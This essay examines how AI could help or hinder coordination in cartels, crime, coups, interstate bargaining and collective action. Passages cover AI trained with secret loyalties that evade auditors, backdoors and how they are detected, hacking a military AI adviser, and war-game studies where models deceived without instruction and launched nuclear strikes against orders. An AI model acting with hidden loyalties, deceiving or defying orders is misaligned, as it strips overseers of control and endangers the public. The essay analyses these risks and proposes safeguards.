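A public buyer can make it harder for an intermediary to coordinate a bidding cartel by publishing less about the bids. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses auctions in which an intermediary recommends bids and penalises anyone who ignores them. The cartel's highest possible profit is larger when the buyer discloses more about the bids, and when the intermediary can impose a larger penalty. But journalists, residents and economists use the same bids to spot rigged auctions, so publishing less also makes rigging harder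 for them to detect.

### Could criminal groups use the same tools?

Fraudsters and smugglers could in principle gain more than price-fixers from the tools Forethought describes. Price-fixers usually know one another already, while fraudsters and smugglers may have to deal with strangers.

Anyone looking for an accomplice risks approaching an informer. A private registry would let two people reveal their intentions gradually, as each became more confident in the other. But an undercover officer could use the registry in the same way, and the police could use AI to write a convincing criminal profile for the officer.

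Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done their part, addresses the problem of who goes first. Forethought's AI arbitrator can release such payments itself and would add a small penalty for evidence that looks fraudulent. Criminals could use its rulings without help from the courts, but only for disputes worth less than the deposit, and they would have no legal remedy if whoever held the deposit stole it. Many criminal disputes are also about physical events, such as whether a package arrived, and AI arbitrators handle these disputes badly.

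Confidential monitoring might let a gang check whether a courier was stealing without showing everyone the accounts. But the monitoring system would need an accurate record of the gang's business, which would be useful evidence for a prosecutor.

Each tool also requires criminals to trust its operator instead of their accomplices. Criminals trusted ANOM, an encrypted phone service, but the FBI was secretly running it, and in 2021 police in several countries announced more than 800 arrests of people linked to it. Police would have just as much reason to run an AI mediator popular with criminals, and users who suspected this would be slower to rely on it.

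### Partners or replacements?

In the clearest cases from 2025, criminals used AI to do the work of accomplices, not to find them. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, which Anthropic thought would otherwise have required a team. The report also described someone with little technical skill who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. That person found customers in the ordinary way, selling the ransomware on internet forums for $400 to $1,200.

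Europol warned in its March 2025 assessment of organised crime that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. This was a forecast, and investigators had not found such a network.

An AI company is also more likely to notice a criminal using AI in place of a partner than criminals using it to find or trust partners. It can see a customer asking its model to write malicious code, but two accomplices drafting messages with a chatbot may look like any other users, and the company can't see a group that runs an openly available model on its own computers. So these cases show that AI can replace some criminal partners, but we can't tell from them how often it helps partners find or trust each other.

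AI that replaces accomplices may be a harder problem for the police than AI that helps them work together. Leniency deals and informers work because a group has members who can betray it. A fraudster who has replaced four partners with software has nobody left to turn him in, except perhaps the company that provides the software.

### Does automated trust make people behave worse?

Forethought worries that coordination tools could lead to "more selfishness and criminality" by replacing social arrangements that reward good behaviour. It offers no evidence, but the mechanism is easy to imagine. A shopkeeper who depends on his neighbours' good opinion has a reason to be kind even when no contract requires it. If every sale goes through escrow, he depends on their opinion less and has less reason to be kind.

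An experiment in Israeli day-care centres gives the worry some support. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports that when six of ten centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a charge for a service, and their sense of obligation to the teachers didn't return when the charge ended. However, a late fee differs from an AI arbitrator, and escrow may also let honest strangers trade when they otherwise never would have.

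Social pressure can also work against outsiders. The Kumatori ring operated through a local contractors' association, and its members shared out the work evenly at the town's expense. If automated tools weakened such loyalties, some cartels would lose what holds them together. But the tools might also replace loyalty, letting companies with no history together collude as easily as those that have long trusted one another. To test whether the tools weaken loyalty, an experiment could have some people trade through automated escrow for several months while others rely on reputation, then remove the escrow and compare how often each group cheats.

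## Could AI let a small group seize power?

A price-fixing ring can succeed by staying hidden for years, but coup plotters need secrecy only until the day they act. After that, they need everyone to know about the coup and believe it has already succeeded.

In a military coup, officers use troops to remove a government. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually disables the courts, legislators and officials who could stop him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) counts more than 200 successful coups by force or the threat of force between 1950 and 2010. Such coups have become less common and hardly ever happen in established democracies, where executive coups are the greater worry. Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup in an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025, episode 46). It had been a fairly healthy democracy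 for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

### Why officers join a coup they dislike

For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, with Ghana as his main example (Anderson 2016). He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which officers join whichever side they expect to win. Most of those he interviewed said their own politics had little to do with their choice. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh found it inadequate to explain coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins.

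Take an officer who prefers the government, so that standing by it is worth 2 to him whatever happens. Ending up on the losing side, which may mean prison or death, costs him 10. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, staying loyal is worth 2 − 10p and joining is worth −10(1 − p). Joining is better when

−10(1 − p) > 2 − 10p, or p > 0.6.

He will therefore join a coup he opposes if he thinks its chances are better than 60%. If loyalty were worth 8 to him, he would join only if he thought they were better than 90%. The other officers are making the same calculation, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails.

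Plotters therefore try to shape expectations. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have won, and every hour without visible resistance makes the announcement more believable. Davidson described another tactic from the book, in which the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

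This is how a minority can win. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army might be enough even if most of the rest prefer the government, because the majority don't know they are the majority and can't safely ask one another. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* similarly says that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

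The evidence for the theory is good but not conclusive, partly because officers have reasons to deny political motives afterwards. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often. This fits the theory, because generals can call meetings and issue orders through normal channels, but generals also command more troops. Turkey is a mixed case, since junior officers took power there in 1960 but attempts from outside the chain of command failed in 1962, 1963 and 2016. In 2016, the plotters made a state television presenter read out their statement, but President Erdoğan soon appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people into the streets.

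A group that wins over the army can still lose power later. Davidson said that after one military coup in Ghana, discontent became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

### Coordinating people or replacing them

A small group with too few supporters to seize power can use AI to recruit more or to reduce the number it needs. Discussions of AI and coups often treat these as the same, although they depend on different technology.

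*AI-Enabled Coups* mostly discusses how AI could let people seize power with fewer supporters. Forethought observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to obey. AI systems that could do all of their jobs would remove this dependence. Most of the scenarios involve weapons that need no soldiers. In one exception, which closely follows Singh, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military relies on and make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support.

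A separate danger is that AI could help plotters find and trust one another. Forethought raises this in the 2026 catalogue of coordination tools, but doesn't work out how such a plot would run. These tools need AI not much more advanced than today's, whereas replacing an army requires machines that can fight.

The two kinds of help can also reinforce each other. For example, an army might have 100 units in ten groups of ten. Each unit will join a coup only once enough others have. Units in the first group need 5 others to have joined, those in the second need 10, those in the third need 20, and so on up to 90 for the last group. No unit will go first, so there is no coup. But if the president replaces the first group with machines that obey only him, the machines move first, the second group joins them, then the third, and eventually all 100 units are on his side, though 90 of them are made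 up of people who could have refused. If the second group had needed 15 units instead of 10, the coup would have stalled after the machines moved.

### Three ways to need fewer people

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, since nobody expects today's drones to check whether an order is legal. In a crisis, the army might rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, without clear guidance about which takes priority. Davidson thinks an army like this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Even people with equally good AI might be unable to intervene, because they couldn't install it on the army's robots.

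Another risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Secret loyalty would be useful to the head of an AI company, who has no authority over the army. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later generations, including systems that design or control weapons.

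Davidson sees serious obstacles to this plan. Someone might run a new test on a stored copy of the model five years later and expose the scheme. A modern military would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the company would have to keep control of them while contractors and security staff looked for flaws. A president who openly demands loyalty avoids the risk of exposure.

As a further obstacle, Filan suggested that an executive who can build an AI with hidden loyalties has to wonder whether it also has hidden goals of its own. If he is 95% sure that it doesn't, he still faces a 1 in 20 chance of handing the country to the AI. Davidson replied that the company might have excellent private tests for such goals, which it had never trained the AI to pass. But he accepted that plotters would probably need to deploy their AI in the military faster than their rivals did, so fear of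 losing control might deter some of them.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that far surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers, and once AI does the research, those developers may need few employees with access to their best models. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could perhaps run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

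Davidson thinks it is "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough. He expects a leader to use it mainly to get loyal AI into important institutions, for example by asking for advice on how to win the political argument.

### Paths to a coup and ways to block them

Four of the paths that Forethought describes use military AI, and a fifth covers coups and power grabs of the familiar kind.

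| Path | Must the military already use autonomous weapons? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that obey one leader | Yes | Divide command among many people |
| Weapons with a secret loyalty | Yes | Use several independent AI developers |
| Hacking the military's weapons | Yes | Use AI to secure vital systems first |
| Building a private robot force | No | Put weapons development under government oversight |
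| AI help with a conventional coup or executive power grab | No | Ban partisan use of government AI and share strategy tools widely |

The last path needs the least new technology. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences while ignoring the same offences by supporters. Job losses and international tension caused by AI might also create turmoil that makes coups more likely. And a government funded by taxes on AI companies may depend less on its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues often do.

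Divided command is probably the safeguard that best fits Singh's theory. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 drones and each junior officer commands 20. A general who wants to use them illegally has to persuade 50 officers, so he still has to coordinate people even after drones replace soldiers. Forethought also considers requiring several officials to approve before large groups of drones can act together, possibly with a judicial veto. A more speculative proposal would ban using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens and rely on human soldiers to deal with human insurrections.

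Secret loyalties require different measures. Auditors would examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Separate teams would handle training and testing, since someone who can read the tests can teach a model to pass them. A company could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check later that nobody had altered it. Davidson also suggests having competing developers check one another. For instance, one company's AI might control a robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down.

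All these checks take time and money, and Forethought concedes that a leader determined to seize power could remove many of them. It expects that some would be hard for him to remove alone, because powerful people who stood to lose could resist. It also thinks that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so measures that a determined plotter could defeat might still prevent most attempts.

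### Could plotters organise through an AI go-between?

Someone planning a coup has to ask for support before knowing who is safe to ask, and the chance of a leak grows with every person approached. A confidential AI mediator could in theory collect conditional promises. Each commander would tell it privately, "I will join if at least 29 others do." The mediator would tell nobody until 30 commanders had promised, then inform all of them at once.

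This scheme is vulnerable because promises to commit treason are easy to fake and impossible to enforce. A loyal officer could promise to join, wait for the mediator to reveal the plot and then report it. Several loyal officers could bring the count to 30 and then stay in their barracks, leaving the real plotters to act with far less support than they expected. The government might also secretly run the mediator, as the FBI ran ANOM.

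An honest count could also hurt the plotters by revealing how much support they really have. If 30 of 100 commanders support a coup, the plotters usually need the other 70 to think the number is much higher, but a mediator that everyone trusted would report 30. The plotters would therefore want accurate information for themselves and false information for everyone else. Hacking a trusted adviser, as in the scenario above, might help them more than a private registry of promises would.

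Charter tech, software that looks for weak points in rules, has a clearer use in an executive coup, which often proceeds through technically legal steps. It might show a president which vacant post, emergency power or voting rule they could use to remove the most opposition. Opponents could run the same analysis, but repairing a constitution usually takes longer than exploiting it. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, needs the approval of 38 states. But a court or opposition party that knows about a loophole can prepare for its misuse, and a legislature can close some gaps with ordinary laws.

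### How defenders could use the same functions

The 70 loyal commanders in this example could stop the coup if each knew about the others. They could use conditional promises too, such as "I will refuse unlawful orders if at least 50 others do." Because this promise is legal, they could make it openly and well in advance. Civil servants, judges and broadcasters could make similar ones. If a plotter later claimed that the whole army supported him, everyone would already know that this was false.

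In Singh's account, minorities win because the majority can't tell how large it is. So a tool that reliably revealed what people wanted should usually favour the larger side. In a stable democracy, the majority probably wants to keep the constitution, but in a hated dictatorship it may want a coup, and the tool would then help people overthrow a ruler with no democratic claim to power. Forethought notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's ability to network.

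Defenders against a coup must make their arrangements beforehand, because plotters choose when to strike. Those arrangements must not depend on a single channel that an attacker could seize or hack. If there were a public list of officers who had promised to refuse unlawful orders, a president planning an executive coup could use it to decide whom to dismiss. A confidential count would protect the officers' names, but they would have to trust the system that did the counting.

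These methods also work less well as machines replace people. Soldiers' promise to refuse matters a great deal if 90 of an army's 100 units are human, but may make little difference if only 10 are. A country that wants to keep this protection has to decide, before anyone attempts a coup, how much of its army to automate and who may give the machines orders.

### How much of the required AI exists?

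Forethought acknowledges that all three risk factors require AI capabilities far beyond those of 2025. Openly and secretly loyal systems are dangerous mainly after governments and armies have deployed them widely. In the 2025 interview, Davidson thought AI was already becoming very persuasive, but expected skill at political strategy to come later. Political plans take a long time to play out and their success is hard to measure, so developers have much less to train on than they do for coding or mathematics.

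The gap has narrowed since then, most clearly in hacking. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first. This resembles the safeguard of securing vital systems before attackers get the same capability. It also let a private company decide who could use a powerful tool and who could prepare for it. But hacking skill alone isn't enough to take over an army. The plotters in that scenario also need an army full of autonomous weapons that share flaws they can exploit all at once.

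*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models well enough to evade auditors who see only a model's answers. It also describes a widely used model that looked up a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a commercial product can defer to one individual without telling its users, though such deference falls far short of plotting for him.

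Detection has advanced too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies three signs of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model meets a particular trigger. Backdoors are difficult to detect because the models behave normally almost all the time. Some secret loyalties may be even harder to find. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes models that wait for a fixed trigger from models that continually judge whether to act, and models that take one planned action from models that choose their own. Methods that look for triggers may miss models that don't have one. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes further research on the problem, but it is labelled a rough note, with a warning not to place too much confidence in it.

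These findings make parts of the argument more plausible without showing how likely a coup is. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, which he called "very made up". He reached this figure partly by imagining two necessary steps, each with a 40% chance, though these would give 16%. He added that the total might need to be higher because either a president or a company could attempt a coup. He gave no time frame. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the risk seriously.

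### Doesn't force still need people?

Soldiers, mechanics, fuel suppliers and power-station workers can all refuse to help someone seize power, and robots won't replace most of them soon. But Forethought argues that plotters need only part of the military, because in past coups a few battalions have been enough when other forces stayed out. Its report also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But robots that can match people at every physical task don't exist yet.

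A small group would need less automation to seize power than to keep it. A small automated force might capture a capital if everyone else hesitated. To govern afterwards, the plotters would still need electricity, food and taxes, and workers could strike as long as machines couldn't replace them. Partial automation might therefore produce more coups that succeed at first but fail within a year. The Ghanaian officers' rule, which didn't involve AI, also eventually failed. The worst outcome that Forethought describes, a ruler who no longer needs anyone and stays in power indefinitely, requires automating most of the economy as well as the army.

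### Could one faction capture the safeguards?

Whoever writes the rules for military AI, audits it or holds the off-switch gains some power over it. A president could fill the audit office with supporters. A company could write rules that restrain the government but not its own executives. Contracts offer less protection than Forethought suggests. It argues that governments can't unilaterally change the terms on which companies sell them AI, but a government can threaten a company, buy from a more willing one or pass a law.

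The usual remedy is to divide control among bodies that don't trust one another, such as rival parties, courts, companies and allied governments. This fails if they all rely on the same AI. A reader commenting on *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a version of Forethought's catalogue, warned that tools built on one kind of model would share its failures and favouritism. If a legislature and a president both consult models from the same company, a hidden bias could mislead both. For similar reasons, Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could still be safer than the present arrangement, in which companies face few constraints, but he prefers several regulated developers.

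Teaching military AI to obey the law instead of a person helps only if someone can determine what the law requires. Letting the supreme court decide every case would allow the judges to stage a coup. Davidson suggested training the systems to predict what reasonable judges would decide in good faith, though people would argue over which judges count as reasonable.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that such an army might obey the law too strictly. The American colonies, for example, broke away from Britain illegally. If California declared independence illegally with wide public support, human soldiers could decide what to do at the time, but someone would have to write an automated army's instructions years before the crisis.

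## Could AI-assisted bargaining and verification help states avoid war?

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would usually be better off agreeing on the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders fail to do so.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A can expect 0.5 from a war (0.6 − 0.1) and B can expect 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1). Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory therefore leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so it widens as the costs of war rise.

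Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the disputed prize can't be divided, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. An AI negotiator might help by searching through many such trades.

His model also leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others bear the losses. If A's leader personally expects a net benefit of 0.15 from fighting, on top of the 0.6, he will demand at least 0.75, but B will offer at most 0.7, so even a better mediator can't find terms both would accept.

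### When both sides are too confident

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is only 0.5. A won't accept less than 0.7 and B won't give up more than 0.6, so no share satisfies both.

States that disagree about their relative strength could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Many Russians badly underestimated the Japanese military. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army. The Japanese might have convinced the Russians by explaining how they planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work.

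Private mediation is meant to address this problem. Japan could have shown an AI mediator its plans and the condition of its troops, and the mediator could have told both governments only its estimate of who would win. Even that would reveal something, since an unexpectedly high estimate of Japan's chances would give Russia reason to look for a surprise. The mediator would also need to check the evidence, because Japan could have faked evidence of its military strength as easily as it could have boasted about it.

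If both sides agree that state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and hide only how much the war would hurt them, a mediator can propose that A get 60% of what is in dispute. Each side then gets the share it would expect from fighting, without the harm of a war, so both should accept. The mediator doesn't need to know how much harm each side expects. Hidden strength is harder to deal with because it changes what each side could win by fighting.

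### Why honesty costs some deals

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a mediator can't secure every worthwhile sale when both sides can lie or walk away and nobody subsidises the deal.

Suppose a mediator has the buyer pay whatever the seller says the item is worth, and gives the seller whatever the buyer says it is worth. Neither can get a better price by lying. But if the seller says $40 and the buyer says $70, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $70, and the mediator has to supply the missing $30, which is the entire gain from the sale. Allowing lies doesn't help, because for any procedure in which people lie, there is an honest one that produces the same result.

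Hidden military strength creates a similar problem. Suppose A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and only A knows which. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong A won't accept less than 0.8. If the mediator always gives A 0.8, B keeps 0.2, less than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting. If the mediator gives A 0.8 only when A says it is strong, a weak A will also claim to be strong.

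To keep A honest, the mediator has to make claiming strength risky. It could give A 0.4 if A admits to being weak, and let the talks fail two-thirds of the time if A claims to be strong. If a weak A lied, it would get 0.8 a third of the time and 0.2 from war the rest of the time, which averages 0.4, so it would gain nothing by lying. But war then breaks out in a third of all cases. Subtler schemes can reduce the risk, but with these numbers none can eliminate it. The mediator would also have to let talks fail even when it could see a settlement that both sides would accept. Software might follow such a rule more reliably than a diplomat, but governments may not want a mediator that sometimes deliberately allows a war.

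If another country paid B slightly more than 0.1 to accept a settlement that always gave A 0.8, both sides would prefer the settlement to fighting. American aid to Egypt and Israel since their 1979 peace treaty works a little like this.

Forethought suggested designing mediators so that negotiators rarely benefit from lying. A commenter questioned whether this was worth attempting, arguing that since some good deals must be lost anyway, a designer might as well reward complete honesty and accept the loss. One reply was that the theorems assume perfectly rational players, and real negotiators often can't work out when a lie would help them. Another reply pointed to reputation, repeated dealings and bringing in more parties or issues, though without a theorem to support this. It also mentioned claims that the losses are small in practice. The commenter skimmed a paper on that point and was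 unconvinced, because it allowed each side only a few possible valuations, whereas real bargainers can have many.

The first reply will probably become weaker as AI delegates improve, since a capable delegate could judge better than its human principal when to lie. Repeated dealing seems more promising, because a state caught lying to a mediator would find it harder to use one again. But a government that expects a war to decide its survival may not care much about later negotiations. Adding parties has firmer support than the reply gave it. Economists have shown that in ordinary markets the loss shrinks towards zero as buyers and sellers multiply. But with shared goods the loss gets worse as the group grows, and many international disputes have only two main parties.

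### When one side is getting stronger

Two states can agree on their chances of winning a war and still fight, because one expects the other to break a deal later. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields income of 1 a year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, so permanent ownership is worth 10. A has a 0.4 probability of winning a war today, but it is rearming, and from next year the probability will be 0.6. War costs each side 1.

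If B fights now, it expects 5 (0.6 × 10 − 1). If it waits, A will be strong enough from next year to demand 0.7 of the income every year. Even if A lets B keep everything this year, B's total is only 3.7, so B attacks. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 0.4 a year, worth 4 to A and 6 to B, compared with 3 and 5 from war. But A can't commit to asking for no more than that once it is stronger.

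Fearon gives the general condition for an attack. If A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ and δ is the value today of a dollar next year, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

In this example, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.01. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept next year rather than an attack by A.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rose by only five percentage points a year for four years, A could keep the peace by leaving B 95% of the income in the first year, falling to 80% in the fourth. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war, including fights over territory that would make its owner stronger.

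First-strike advantages can also make a deal impossible to keep. If A wins 75% of the time when it attacks first but only 45% when B does, and war again costs each side 0.1 of the prize, A will attack if it gets less than 0.65 of the prize, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55. Fearon thinks such advantages rarely cause a war by themselves, but they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept. AI could reduce the advantage of striking first by giving early warning of an attack, or increase it by making attacks faster.

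Better information can also make a war start sooner. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain that it was unwilling to satisfy Hitler. If a mediator had revealed Hitler's aims in 1936, the war might have begun earlier, though perhaps on better terms for Britain. Hidden information is also a poor explanation for long civil wars, since both sides usually know each other's abilities well after a few years of fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

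### How confidential monitoring would work

A rising state could reassure its rival by agreeing to rearm slowly, if the rival could check that it was doing so. As of 2026, confidential monitoring for this purpose exists only as a design. Forethought's procedure would have six steps if applied to a treaty limiting missiles, and both governments would have to trust each one.

| Step | What the inspected state must trust | What the other state must trust |
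|---|---|---|
| Agree on the questions | The answers won't reveal other secrets | The questions cover the main ways to cheat |
| Set up the AI auditor | The software has no hidden channel to the rival | The inspected state hasn't altered the software |
| Give it the records | Nobody can copy them from the auditor | The records are genuine and complete |
| Let it request missing material | Its requests will stay within the agreement | It will report any refusal |
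| Send both states the report | The report contains only the agreed conclusions | The report admits any doubts about access or tampering |
| Delete the data | No copy survives | The conclusions are sound, since nobody can recheck them |

Even well-chosen questions can reveal too much if the other state can keep asking them. The answer to "Do you have more than 200 missiles?" reveals little, but eight yes-or-no questions, each chosen after the previous answer, are enough to find any number from 0 to 255. The treaty would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their subject.

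Deleting the evidence protects the inspected state but makes disputes harder to resolve. If the rival thinks the auditor made a mistake, nobody can go back and check. The states could keep an encrypted copy that opens only with both governments' consent, but then the inspected state has to trust the encryption for years.

Forged evidence is probably the hardest problem. An auditor that sees only digital files may be reading records of an army that doesn't exist. Proving which program the auditor is running wouldn't help, because the records fed into it could still be false. Forethought imagines that robot inspectors might eventually visit sites and interview staff.

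How much B learns from an audit depends on the auditor's reliability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and the auditor catches 90% of cheats but wrongly accuses 5% of honest states. A clean report reduces the chance that A is cheating to about 1%. An accusation raises it to 67%, so one accusation in three is false, and an accusation alone is a poor reason to start a war. B learns almost nothing from a clean report if A can forge records so well that the auditor catches only 20% of cheating, because the report then reduces the chance from 10% to just under 9%.

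Monitoring also doesn't punish a state that breaks its promise. It helps most when it detects cheating early enough for the rival to respond, for example by rearming too. Governments may also ignore the findings. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, notes that the belief that Saddam Hussein would not keep a deal on nuclear weapons worked against a negotiated solution before the 2003 Iraq war. That March, international inspectors reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began within two weeks. But Fearon adds that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if the parties can never trust each other.

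### How AI negotiators behave

Experiments with AI negotiators have mostly involved much smaller stakes than war. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The researchers rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, using GPT-4.5 to score dominance from 0 to 100. Warmth was an important predictor of success. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in the agreements they reached, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes.

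People who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways, so we can't be sure that warmth itself made the difference. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test: vary an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps, and hold each setting steady across many negotiations.

A government might well choose a dominant delegate because it wants the larger share. It may also fail to notice that its delegate is weak, as happened to people in Anthropic's office market, who lost a few dollars on a household item. A poor country with a weaker model could give up far more territory than it needed to and still consider the deal fair. However, the negotiators in these experiments could not start a war, and the experiments did not test whether a confidential mediator can get rival states to tell the truth.

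### What language models do in a nuclear crisis

Early war games with language models produced worrying results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models made military and foreign-policy decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated, though violent and nuclear actions were rare. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some deceived others without being told to or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

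In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, so they could bluff. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

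Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended. None of the models chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, and when they backed down, they only reduced the violence.

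GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Human mediators often set deadlines to force an agreement, which could be dangerous if AI delegates behave the same way. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be certain that time pressure caused the difference.

The game was also a poor test of bargaining because its turns had no stage for negotiating terms and every game ended with a winner. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the two sides can divide the territory, but they risk missing a deal both want. Payne's results are better evidence about AI advisers in contests that one side must win.

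*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied them to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

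GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. Recommending one action in a described crisis is a different task from playing many turns against an opponent who keeps escalating. A government that tested its AI adviser only with single questions might be badly surprised by its advice in a real crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a state should cooperate with an arms-control agreement. GLM advised against cooperating in 72% of answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 favored cooperating in more than half. The refusal rates probably overstate the models' opposition to arms control. When the researchers reran a few prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Such conditions are only useful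 if each state can check that the other meets them, so confidential monitoring might make these models' advice more cooperative.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A state that relied on such an inconsistent model to negotiate might tell a mediator one day that it needs half the territory and the next day that it needs two-thirds.

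The models also answered differently depending on the country named, choosing a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect real differences in strategy. It would still be a problem for a mediator meant to treat both sides alike. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human advisers. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared models with humans in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

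### The same tools can make threats believable

A rising state that could bind itself to modest demands would remove its rival's reason to attack. But the same means of commitment could also bind a state to its threats. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out.

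In the first example, both sides preferred any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If A programs its weapons to attack unless it gets 0.69, and B knows that nobody can stop them, B is better off accepting 0.31 than fighting for an expected 0.3. A therefore gets almost all the benefit of avoiding war. B has the same incentive to commit first. If A binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 while B binds itself to give no more than 0.55, they fight even though each would have preferred the other's terms to war. In Payne's games, the other side responded to threats more often by escalating than by giving in.

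Confidential monitoring could make this worse. An auditor that can prove state A's missiles will stay in their silos might also be able to prove that they will launch automatically if state B refuses A's demands.

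## Could AI help large groups resist exploitation?

Suppose a landlord overcharges each of 100 tenants by $100. A lawyer would recover all $10,000 for a fee of $4,000, yet the tenants may do nothing. Some hope the others will pay the lawyer, some fear the landlord will take revenge on whoever complains first, and some don't know that anyone else objects.

Each obstacle needs a different tool. Assurance contracts are pledges that bind only if enough people join, so nobody contributes to a campaign that fails for lack of support. Information escrows hold back a complaint until someone else makes a matching one, so nobody has to come forward alone. Large-scale facilitation can show people how many others agree with them. Only facilitation depends on AI, although language models could make pledges and escrows easier to run.

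### Pledges that bind only if others join

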